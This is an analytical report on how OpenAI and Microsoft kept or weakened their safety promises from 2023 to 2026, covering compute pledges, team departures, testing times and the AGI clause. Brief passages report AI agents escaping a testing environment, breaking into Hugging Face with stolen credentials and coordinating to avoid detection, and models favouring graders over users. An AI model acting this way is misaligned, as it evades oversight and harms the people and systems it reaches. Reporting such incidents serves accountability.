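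The release's claim of "shared principles on ethics and trust" is also untestable, because the companies never said which principles they shared. It comes a little closer to being testable, since Microsoft had committed itself to transparency in its own AI principles in 2019. Semafor argued that disclosing the India trial and its results was the "bare minimum" this principle required. The argument is persuasive, but it applies to a principle Microsoft published separately from the release.

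The test came before the promises of January 2023, so it did not break them, but it is relevant to what the companies chose to leave out. Two months after Gupta's complaint, OpenAI told the public that learning from real-world use was critical to safety, and neither company mentioned the safety board that Microsoft had bypassed. An innocent explanation is that the board had not yet completed a formal review, so there was little to announce. Mentioning the board would also have invited questions about how it was working.

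### The Bing launch and Microsoft's ethics team

Microsoft launched the new Bing to a limited group of users in early February 2023, about two weeks after the investment announcement. Within days the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and wanted to escape the confines of a search engine. Microsoft responded by capping conversations at five turns, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. Jordi Ribas, who ran search, said very long sessions could confuse the model and produce "a tone that we did not intend".

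Two Microsoft executives defended the approach. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, said of Roose's conversation that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Yusuf Mehdi, a vice president, told Axios that month that no one can build the perfect product in a lab and that "you have to get it out and test it with people". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights quotes Mehdi's remark in *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Users do try things that testers don't think of, but Microsoft had already tested its chatbot with people in India and had missed what they reported.

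Microsoft did substantial work before the launch. Brad Smith, its president, said that researchers, policy experts and engineers had studied the technology's potential harms and built new tools to measure them. In its account for the British summit, Microsoft added that it had worked with OpenAI on adversarial testing of the underlying model, before its own experts ran many rounds of tests on the finished application. The same account lists limits on conversation length among Microsoft's steps to manage risk, but omits that the strict cap came after the bad publicity.

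The Lokmat Times carried an agency summary of a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft to go slowly in adding OpenAI's technology to Bing. This warning concerned the main launch, so it may be separate from the advice against the India test. If both reports are right, Microsoft twice went against the advice of the company whose values it said it shared. However, Shaw said that a predecessor of the safety board had approved the release, which would mean that OpenAI's representatives eventually agreed, whatever its engineers thought.

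The launch is the best available check on the promise that teams "review and synthesize shared lessons". The Indian complaints were the kind of lesson OpenAI had described, yet Parakhin still did not know about them four weeks after the posts went out. Microsoft did change the product within days once the problems became front-page news. The joint teams' discussions are secret, so outsiders cannot test the promise directly, but the little they can see suggests that the reviews were missing important material.

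In March 2023, the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its whole ethics and society team as part of a company-wide cut of 10,000 jobs. The team had helped product designers put the company's AI principles into practice. It had about 30 people in 2020, and a reorganisation in October 2022 reduced it to about seven, so most of the reduction came before the January 2023 announcement.

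Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the rules, and said it had been adding responsible AI staff across its product teams. That defence is reasonable as far as it goes, since the January post mentioned the Responsible AI Standard and not the ethics team, and the Standard stayed in force. By October 2023 Microsoft was also describing a dedicated group of AI testers and a council of senior executives for difficult cases. But rules need people who will raise them with hurried product managers, and Microsoft got rid of some of those people while it was adding OpenAI's models to its products. Outsiders can't check whether the remaining staff applied the Standard as strictly, so this claim is untestable too.

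### The dismissal and return of Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, using the power that the January post had presented as a protection for safety. They said that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". GZERO Media's *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee* recounts that staff and Microsoft then pressed them to take him back. He returned within days, and McCauley and Helen Toner, two of the directors who had voted to remove him, left the board.

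Toner later testified that there was "no one single cause" for the board's decision to remove Altman. She cited a pattern of behaviour concerning his honesty and his resistance to oversight. The directors did not describe the dispute as one between safety and profit, but it was indirectly connected with safety, because directors can't oversee safety if the chief executive withholds the information they need. In the case of the India test, they heard about a problem by accident. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, a May 2026 report on the trial, lists the India deployment among the red flags for the board.

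The claim about non-profit control held in a narrow sense, since the non-profit still governed OpenAI at the end of 2023. The directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, and they used it, but they could not make the decision last. Most of the company's value lay in its staff and its access to Microsoft's computers, and the directors controlled neither. When Microsoft announced its January 2023 deal with OpenAI, it said that it shared OpenAI's vision, and OpenAI said that the deal left the non-profit in charge. Ten months later, Microsoft helped to reverse the dismissal. It had billions of dollars to protect, and it broke no promise by intervening, since it had never agreed to stay out of OpenAI's governance.

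A legally binding term can therefore still fail in practice when the people bound by it are free to leave. A careful reader in January 2023 could have anticipated part of this, because OpenAI named the body with formal control but did not say what would happen if that body and the main investor disagreed.

### What the Musk trial added

Much of the inside evidence about these years became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and provided most of its early money, sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying the non-profit's mission. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports his argument that keeping AI from "killing us all" required keeping it away from people who wanted to make money from it. OpenAI replied that Musk had been comfortable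 with a for-profit company as long as he expected to control it.

Altman also argued for the deals. He testified that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop AI that was both powerful and safe, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. The January 2023 post follows the same reasoning. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI from 2021 until the company disbanded her team in 2024, disputed part of it. Under cross-examination, she accepted that commercial products needed huge amounts of computing power but said that the mission did "not necessarily" need it, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports. Her answer depends on what the mission is. A laboratory can study safety on modest hardware, but it would struggle to build AGI first and safely without a partner of Microsoft's size.

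Campbell also gave what seems the most balanced account of the India test. She said the model itself posed no significant risk, but that companies should set strong precedents while the stakes were low, so that people could trust the process once the technology became more dangerous. Nobody has shown that GPT-4 seriously harmed anyone in India, but the test was an early chance to see whether a safety review could delay a commercial partner, and the review did not. When questioned by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell also gave what she called a speculative opinion, that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company.

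The most damaging testimony about reviews came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, reports Murati's testimony that Altman told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no". If she is right, Altman treated the review as something the legal department could waive, and misreported what the department had said. Murati now runs a competing company, but she testified under oath about her own conversation with Altman, so she is a better witness than the people who heard about India second-hand.

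Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist, confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) adds that Sutskever later signed a letter supporting Altman's return because he feared the company would be destroyed. Sutskever estimated his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), so he had little financial reason to embarrass the company. Altman rejected the portrayal of him as dishonest, telling the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

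Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, reported the verdict for OpenAI on 19 May, and Musk said he would appeal. The jurors found that Musk had waited too long to sue, so they did not have to decide whether OpenAI had put profit ahead of safety, whether Altman had misled his colleagues about reviews, or whether Microsoft had ignored the safety board. The verdict is therefore not evidence for or against the companies' safety claims.

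Another court may have to deal with similar questions. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, as Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports.

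## OpenAI's safety teams, compute pledge and release pace after the 2023 investment

OpenAI's January 2023 statement about "the need to prioritize safety" named no action, so nothing the company did afterwards could strictly contradict it. On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised a fifth of its computing power to the work. That promise is the closest thing to a measure of what "prioritize" meant, although it was not made in a deal announcement.

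### What the 20% was a share of

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI announces a new team and dedicates "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to "this effort". Further down, it repeats the pledge as a commitment to aligning superintelligence and adds "over the next four years". It calls the new team its main research bet but expects "many teams to contribute".

The pledge doesn't specify how OpenAI would measure the 20%, how it would spread the computing power over the four years, or whether other teams' use would count. Within days, journalists differed on how the 20% would be measured. The South China Morning Post wrote that OpenAI would give 20% of the computing power it had secured "over the next four years", which suggests a share of a growing total. The Decoder wrote of "today's secured computing power", a fixed amount. The words "to date" support The Decoder's reading,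 although "secured" could include machines that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

The team did not know how OpenAI would spread the promised computing power over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team's work, who said nobody ever told them whether the pledge meant 20% in each year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth.

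Suppose OpenAI had 100 machines in July 2023 and doubled its fleet each year, running 100 machines in the first year, then 200, 400 and 800. Over those four years, the fleet would do 1,500 machine-years of work.

| Reading of the pledge | Machine-years in the first year | Machine-years over four years | Share of all computing over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the 2023 machines, in every year | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
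| A fifth of one year's work by the 2023 machines, spread evenly | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| The same amount, mostly in the fourth year | 1 or 2 | 20 | 1.3% |
| A fifth of the whole growing fleet | 20 | 300 | 20% |

The compute pledge is fifteen times as large under the most generous reading as under the least generous. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, evidently thought it was large. He wrote at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

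### What the team received

Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team drew on the regular computing budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. When it asked for more between budgets, senior managers routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team still published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the lack of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

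Five of these people said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and then lost his influence after Altman returned. Another said it had existed from the start. The second account reflects worse on the pledge because, if it is right, OpenAI was already falling short before the boardroom fight gave anyone a reason to punish the team.

The team received less computing power than OpenAI had pledged, according to an April 2026 New Yorker article. Tech Brew summarises the article's figure as about 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, on the oldest hardware. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes the passage, which attributes the percentage to four people who worked on the team or closely with it. The passage also says that when Leike complained, Murati told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

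OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions in 2024. In 2026 it disputed the researchers' belief that it had reserved better chips for work that made money, but the denial Mowshowitz quotes does not address the percentage. An OpenAI researcher who posts as "roon" gave a fuller defence, writing that the alignment team still exists and is among the company's largest and "most compute rich" research programmes. He said it does the same kind of work as Superalignment did, such as looking for deceptive behaviour in models.

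This defence has some merit. In the example above, a fifth of the 2023 machines would be only 2.5% of the fleet by the fourth year, so OpenAI may now devote more compute to alignment than the narrow reading required. The pledge also has until July 2027 to run, and other teams' work arguably counts towards it. But OpenAI has published no accounts that would let anyone check.

OpenAI broke its pledge to the Superalignment team. Of the four readings of the pledge, only the one that puts most of the computing in the final year is compatible with 1% or 2% in the first, and OpenAI closed the team after ten months, well before then. In her reported answer to Leike, Murati did not say that the computing power was coming later.

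Leike told the New Yorker that the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool". OpenAI therefore benefited from the pledge immediately but could delay providing the compute, and only insiders could see whether it was doing so. A company careless about safety could have made the same promise for the same reason. The number made the pledge sound expensive, but it would have needed a yearly schedule and a published account of the compute provided to actually be expensive.

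### Safety teams and departures since 2023

Kahn reports that people leaving OpenAI before late May 2024 had to sign agreements not to criticise the company or lose their vested shares. Altman said that he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. Because the agreements gave people good reason to keep quiet, their public explanations for leaving are probably incomplete, especially for the early departures.

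- July 2023: OpenAI opened Superalignment.
- October 2023: OpenAI opened Preparedness, a team under Aleksander Mądry that assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks.
- April 2024: Daniel Kokotajlo left, later telling Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership". OpenAI also fired Leopold Aschenbrenner of the Superalignment team, whom it accused of leaking information. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, summarises Aschenbrenner's side, which includes his refusal to sign the staff letter demanding that the board resign.
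- May 2024: Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other, and OpenAI closed Superalignment and reassigned its remaining staff of about 25. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Later that month, VentureBeat notes, the company formed a Safety and Security Committee that included many of its directors.
- July 2024: OpenAI moved Mądry to other work. A former senior employee told Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* that he had been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all".
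- September 2024: OpenAI created Mission Alignment, a team under Joshua Achiam that promoted the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone.
- October 2024: Miles Brundage left, as Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reported, and OpenAI closed his AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. Brundage said neither was ready. Obsolete adds that he cited limits on what he could publish.
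- Late 2025: Andrea Vallone, who led safety research on mental health, left, according to a timeline by Gizmodo.
- February 2026: OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment and moved its seven employees elsewhere, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed. Achiam became "chief futurist". The same month OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness.
- July 2026: Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left as OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under one executive, Mia Glaese.
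- August 2026: Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that the head of ethics and the chief futurist were leaving too.

In August 2024, Kokotajlo estimated that about half of the roughly 30 people working on the long-term risks of AGI had left OpenAI (Fortune, 2024). He had quit in protest, so he was not a neutral source, but the named departures are consistent with his estimate.

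Closing a team does not necessarily end its work. Mowshowitz quotes roon's explanation that a team's closure usually has more to do with "people than functions", meaning that a group breaks up when its leader leaves, while others continue the research. This explanation fits Superalignment and AGI Readiness, but not Mission Alignment, whose leader stayed on with a new title.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026 and divided the work among existing teams, with separate owners for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI denied this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). A spokesperson said the company had research leaders for each area, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The newspaper and OpenAI describe much the same arrangement and disagree mainly about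 whether to call it a team. Scandinaro, who led Preparedness for about five months, now works on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves.

OpenAI argues that merging safety with research gives safety staff an earlier say. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* quotes a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, called for safety to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics reply that people who report to the head of research have less power to delay what research produces. Both effects are plausible, and the reporting structure alone isn't enough to tell which is larger. OpenAI has also moved responsibility for safety repeatedly. It announced a four-year programme in 2023 and closed the team in charge of it within a year.

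### The dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing ground and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI that the agents had built their own messaging board and coordinated to avoid detection. OpenAI asked METR to investigate independently, and METR published a detailed report in late August. The senator's letter of 9 September cited new reporting that OpenAI might have limited METR's investigation.

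About three weeks later OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager.

OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations, but did not specify them (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). In a public statement, it said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

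The researchers gave their own account in a letter on 8 October and in separate posts. Korbak said the head of safety told him, only verbally, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Their letter said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material outside the company. It also denied that the researchers had told The Information, a news site, about problems with monitoring Astra, OpenAI's newest model.

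Neither side has published evidence that settles the matter. The different reasons given to Korbak and Wang fit OpenAI's claim of several violations, but also fit a company looking for grounds to remove people it no longer trusted. An employer may have legal reasons to withhold details of a dismissal, so OpenAI's silence is weak evidence against it. Korbak's account is more troubling, because if the company fired its contact with an outside auditor over how he talked to the auditor, his successor will probably tell the auditor less.

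The letter warned that OpenAI might use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much narrower access. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, so the work did not end, but the warning about narrower access was closer to what happened.

### Shorter testing times

The best baseline for OpenAI's testing is GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022 and was released on 14 March 2023. OpenAI said it spent more than six months making the model safer before the public release, and it brought in over 50 outside experts to look for dangerous behaviour. Most of that work came before the January 2023 investment. The six-month figure somewhat overstates how much safety work preceded public use, since Microsoft had reportedly given Bing users in India access to the model during those months.

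OpenAI released GPT-4o, which could respond to speech and images as well as text, on 13 May 2024. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet the launch date, and had sent out invitations to the launch party before staff knew whether the model was safe. "We basically failed at the process," one employee told the newspaper. A member of the Preparedness team said that a week had been enough to complete the tests but was not the best way to do them. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners.

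Kahn reports that five days after the launch, Altman and Greg Brockman responded to Leike's criticism by promising "rigorous testing, careful consideration at every step". The week of tests came before this promise and so did not break it, but it does suggest how far people could rely on it. OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card, with its test results, in August 2024, almost three months after people began using the model.

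In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days for its latest models. Some testers of o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, had less than a week. A person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Heidecke defended the balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI said that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Automated tests can replace much of the labour, but they detect mainly what their designers thought to look for, so they may miss unexpected capabilities like those the GPT-4 tester described.

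That month OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model did not need one because it was not at the frontier. This was defensible under OpenAI's own policy, but developers who used the model had to rely on the company's claim.

Releases then came closer together. GPT-5 appeared on 7 August 2025, GPT-5.1 on 12 November, GPT-5.2 on 11 December and GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, at gaps of 97, 29 and 56 days. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had been 14 months apart. The comparison exaggerates the change, because OpenAI released other models between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the later releases were smaller updates that could reuse earlier tests. OpenAI reported 5,000 hours of adversarial testing for GPT-5, with British and American government testers among its partners, though many people working at once could complete that many hours in a few weeks.

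OpenAI's management accepts that the pace has risen. According to WIRED, Chen wrote in the July 2026 memo that the company was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that "release cycles have come down greatly in turn". He said this had created bigger coordination problems around safety than ever before, and gave this as a reason for the merger. None of this breaks the January 2023 statement, which contained nothing about timing, but it is hard to reconcile with an ordinary meaning of "prioritize", because OpenAI usually shortened testing when it competed with speed.

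### GPT-5.3-Codex and the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, dates from December 2023. The April 2025 version has two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

That revision weakened the framework in two ways. It let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI publicly acknowledged the adjustment. It also removed persuasion, the category in which GPT-4o had received its highest risk score, from the risks OpenAI tracked. OpenAI disclosed both changes and argued that other policies could handle persuasion better.

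GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing it without safeguards that its safety framework required against misalignment, as distinct from human misuse. The group argued that OpenAI had therefore also broken SB 53, the California law on such frameworks.

OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model combined High cyber capability with the ability to work alone over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. It admitted that it had no definitive test for the ability and relied on indirect measures. It also said it was confident it had complied with the law.

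OpenAI may be telling the truth about what it meant, but if the text was ambiguous, one fair reading did require the safeguards. The company could have met that reading or amended the framework before the release. Instead it explained the narrower meaning after a model had reached the threshold. Outsiders can't check what the drafters intended, so they can't determine whether OpenAI broke the rule until a court or regulator interprets the text. Either way, the case shows a weakness in promises that a company interprets for itself.

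The dispute looked rather technical in February but no longer did by July, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had operated from inside OpenAI's own testing environment, over a period of months according to The Next Web. Safeguards against misalignment are meant for that kind of event. The attack does not prove that the missing safeguards would have prevented it, or that GPT-5.3-Codex was involved.

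### The Astra slowdown and outside assessors

OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 is the best evidence in its favour. On 7 August, the company said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities (Constantin, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, 2026). A model reaches that threshold if it can, without human help, find and exploit severe unknown flaws in real software or carry out complex attacks on very secure targets (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls*, 2026). OpenAI paused some internal development and slowed the rest.

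The August 2026 pause was commercially costly, because OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and competing closely with Anthropic. It came after OpenAI had merged safety with research and reportedly broken up Preparedness, so the new structure could still delay a model at least once. But the Hugging Face affair had made another failure unusually damaging, so even a careless company might have paused.

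It is less clear whether the slowdown complied with the framework. The April 2025 version called for a halt to further development at the Critical level until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. A partial pause satisfies that rule only if Astra had not reached that level. OpenAI called the evidence "preliminary" and said Astra "may meet" the threshold in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August. The post also describes tighter security for research environments and wider monitoring of the reasoning that models write out as they work.

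The same day, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework and that the new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. The Superalignment pledge was also for 20%, but the monitoring uses compute throughout model development, so OpenAI cannot easily postpone it to a fourth year, as it could with the pledged compute. Outsiders have only OpenAI's word for the size of the overhead.

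OpenAI has also expanded other safety work. It publishes system cards for its major models, although California's law has made much of that compulsory since January 2026. In April 2026 it launched a Safety Fellowship for outside researchers doing independent work. It had already let Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, stress-test the training it uses to prevent such behaviour. Some of the published results were unflattering. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the joint work showed that, as training progresses, models can increasingly favour what a grader seems to want over what users or OpenAI's leaders have asked for.

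OpenAI made its largest promise of outside testing on 12 September 2026, when Altman said that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Anthropic had just made a similar pledge. Ten days after Altman's statement, OpenAI published the areas it wanted assessors to examine and the principles they should follow. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, notes that the principles include giving the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

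OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them. It also won the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which is valuable because readers of an audit usually cannot tell what the auditor was unable to see.

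The assessors have much less access than employees do. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI can also redact confidential information from the findings. OpenAI responded that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time".

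Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them, but agreed that the programme did not meet the September pledge. OpenAI has not formally withdrawn that pledge. Altman set no date for it, so the company could still keep it by widening access after the pilot. Apollo's four months run until about March 2027. Because Apollo has the right to describe what it could not see, any remaining gap should be easier to measure than the shortfall on the 20% compute pledge was.

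## The AGI clause and the conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI made its pledges about computing power and outside assessors voluntarily and could drop them without anyone's consent. But it could change the "AGI clause" in its contract with Microsoft only if Microsoft agreed. The clause excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI) from Microsoft's licence. Microsoft could build products on OpenAI's earlier technology, but if OpenAI ever created AGI, OpenAI's non-profit would decide what to do with it. The companies rewrote the clause more than once and dropped it on 27 April 2026. By then OpenAI had also accepted safety conditions from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, and no agreement with an investor can release it from those conditions.

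### Whether the clause was about safety

In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI offered Microsoft "some of our pre-AGI technologies". *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019) quoted Greg Brockman as saying that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology, and would refuse if a licence conflicted with its mission. Only OpenAI could declare that it had reached AGI, according to *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025). The only public standard for that decision was the definition in OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of principles: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

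In written testimony to the US Senate in May 2023, Altman presented the arrangement as a protection, describing AGI technologies as "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (Not For Private Gain, 2025), by a former OpenAI employee and several legal and policy advocates, quotes the line as a commitment that OpenAI later abandoned.

The clause can reasonably be read as a safety term. An investor with rights to AGI would want to sell it and press OpenAI to release it. Without such an investor, the non-profit could delay AGI, restrict it or never sell it. OpenAI's limits on investors' profits also reduced their incentive to push for release. The earliest backers could earn at most 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected AGI to be worth many times the cap, with the surplus going to the non-profit.

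The commercial reading of the clause is at least as strong. The clause settled who would own AGI but set no rules for testing or releasing it, so OpenAI could have sold an untested AGI itself. It also didn't cover dangerous systems short of AGI, so Microsoft's licence would still have included a model that could break into secure networks but could not do most office jobs. Any start-up would like to keep its most valuable future product away from an investor, so OpenAI's wish to keep AGI was not evidence that it was careful rather than greedy. The clause also gave OpenAI leverage over Microsoft. Nolan reports that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely, using one high-performing model as an excuse to end or change Microsoft's rights.

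In 2019 the clause was probably both. But it could protect the public only if the contract used "AGI" in roughly the same sense as the Charter, and by 2023 it apparently did not.

### How the companies rewrote it

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause's wording through each agreement. In December 2024, The Information reported that, under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled.

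This definition reversed the purpose Altman had described. The non-profit would get its technology back once it could earn enough to pay investors everything they were owed. A system that could help someone make a biological weapon but earned little would not count as AGI, while a harmless and very popular office assistant might. The companies did not publish the definition, so anyone who read Altman's testimony and looked up "AGI" in the Charter could have misunderstood what the contract protected.

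| Version | What would happen at AGI | What Microsoft gained | What OpenAI gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Microsoft's licence would not cover it | The position of preferred partner for selling earlier technology | $1 billion, and control of AGI |
| 2023, as reported | The same, but only once OpenAI's systems could earn about $100 billion | Protection against an early declaration | Probably the new investment |
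| October 2025 | After an expert panel agreed, Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue | Rights to models and products until 2032, including AGI; freedom to build AGI itself | Support for its restructuring; freedom to buy computing power without offering Microsoft first refusal |
| April 2026 | Nothing | Payments from OpenAI until 2030 regardless of progress; no more payments to OpenAI | Sales through any cloud company; a cap on what it pays Microsoft |

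OpenAI (2025) announced the October version on the day it completed its restructuring. The panel of independent experts would meet only after OpenAI had declared AGI, and could only confirm or reject the declaration. It would have no role if OpenAI built AGI without declaring it. The panel therefore guarded only against a mistaken declaration, which would have cost Microsoft money, even though it sounds like a safety measure. In the announcement, the companies did not name the experts or say who would choose them.

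The same agreement removed most of the clause's value to the public. Microsoft's rights to models and products now extended to those built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", a phrase the companies did not define. The terms that still depended on AGI mostly concerned money and exclusivity. One exception was OpenAI's confidential research methods, which Microsoft would lose the right to use when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft could also now pursue AGI alone. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to compute thresholds, but the companies set these well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models.

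On 27 February 2026 the two companies said in a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were "unchanged". This remained accurate until the April agreement two months later, in which OpenAI (2026) committed to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes those words to mean that the AGI clause is no longer in effect, as does Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. The April announcement covers models and products but not research methods, so outsiders cannot tell what became of the exception for them. Like several other deals of 2026, it contains no safety claim.

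Foley gives an entirely commercial account of the background. OpenAI had already arranged to use Google's cloud, and in February Amazon had said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI and would distribute one of its products. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal but did not go to court. The April agreement allowed what OpenAI was already doing and removed the AGI clause in the process.

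Two companies will drop a term like the AGI clause whenever both gain by it, regardless of its value to the public, which has no vote on the change and no contract of its own to enforce. Suppose, with invented figures, that removing the clause is worth $10 billion to Microsoft and costs OpenAI $4 billion in bargaining power. Any payment from Microsoft to OpenAI between those two sums leaves both better off, so they should make the trade even if the clause was sparing the public an expected loss of $50 billion.

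The clause was a binding term, and the verdict is "weakened". The companies changed it by agreement, as they were entitled to do, and they announced the last two changes. The 2023 change is harder to excuse, because they kept it secret while OpenAI continued to present the non-profit's control of AGI as a safeguard.

### The attorneys general's conditions

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The non-profit would have stopped overseeing the business and instead run charitable projects in fields such as health care and education. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it was incorporated, and California, where it operates, not to object. Both in effect objected to the first plan, and OpenAI revised it.

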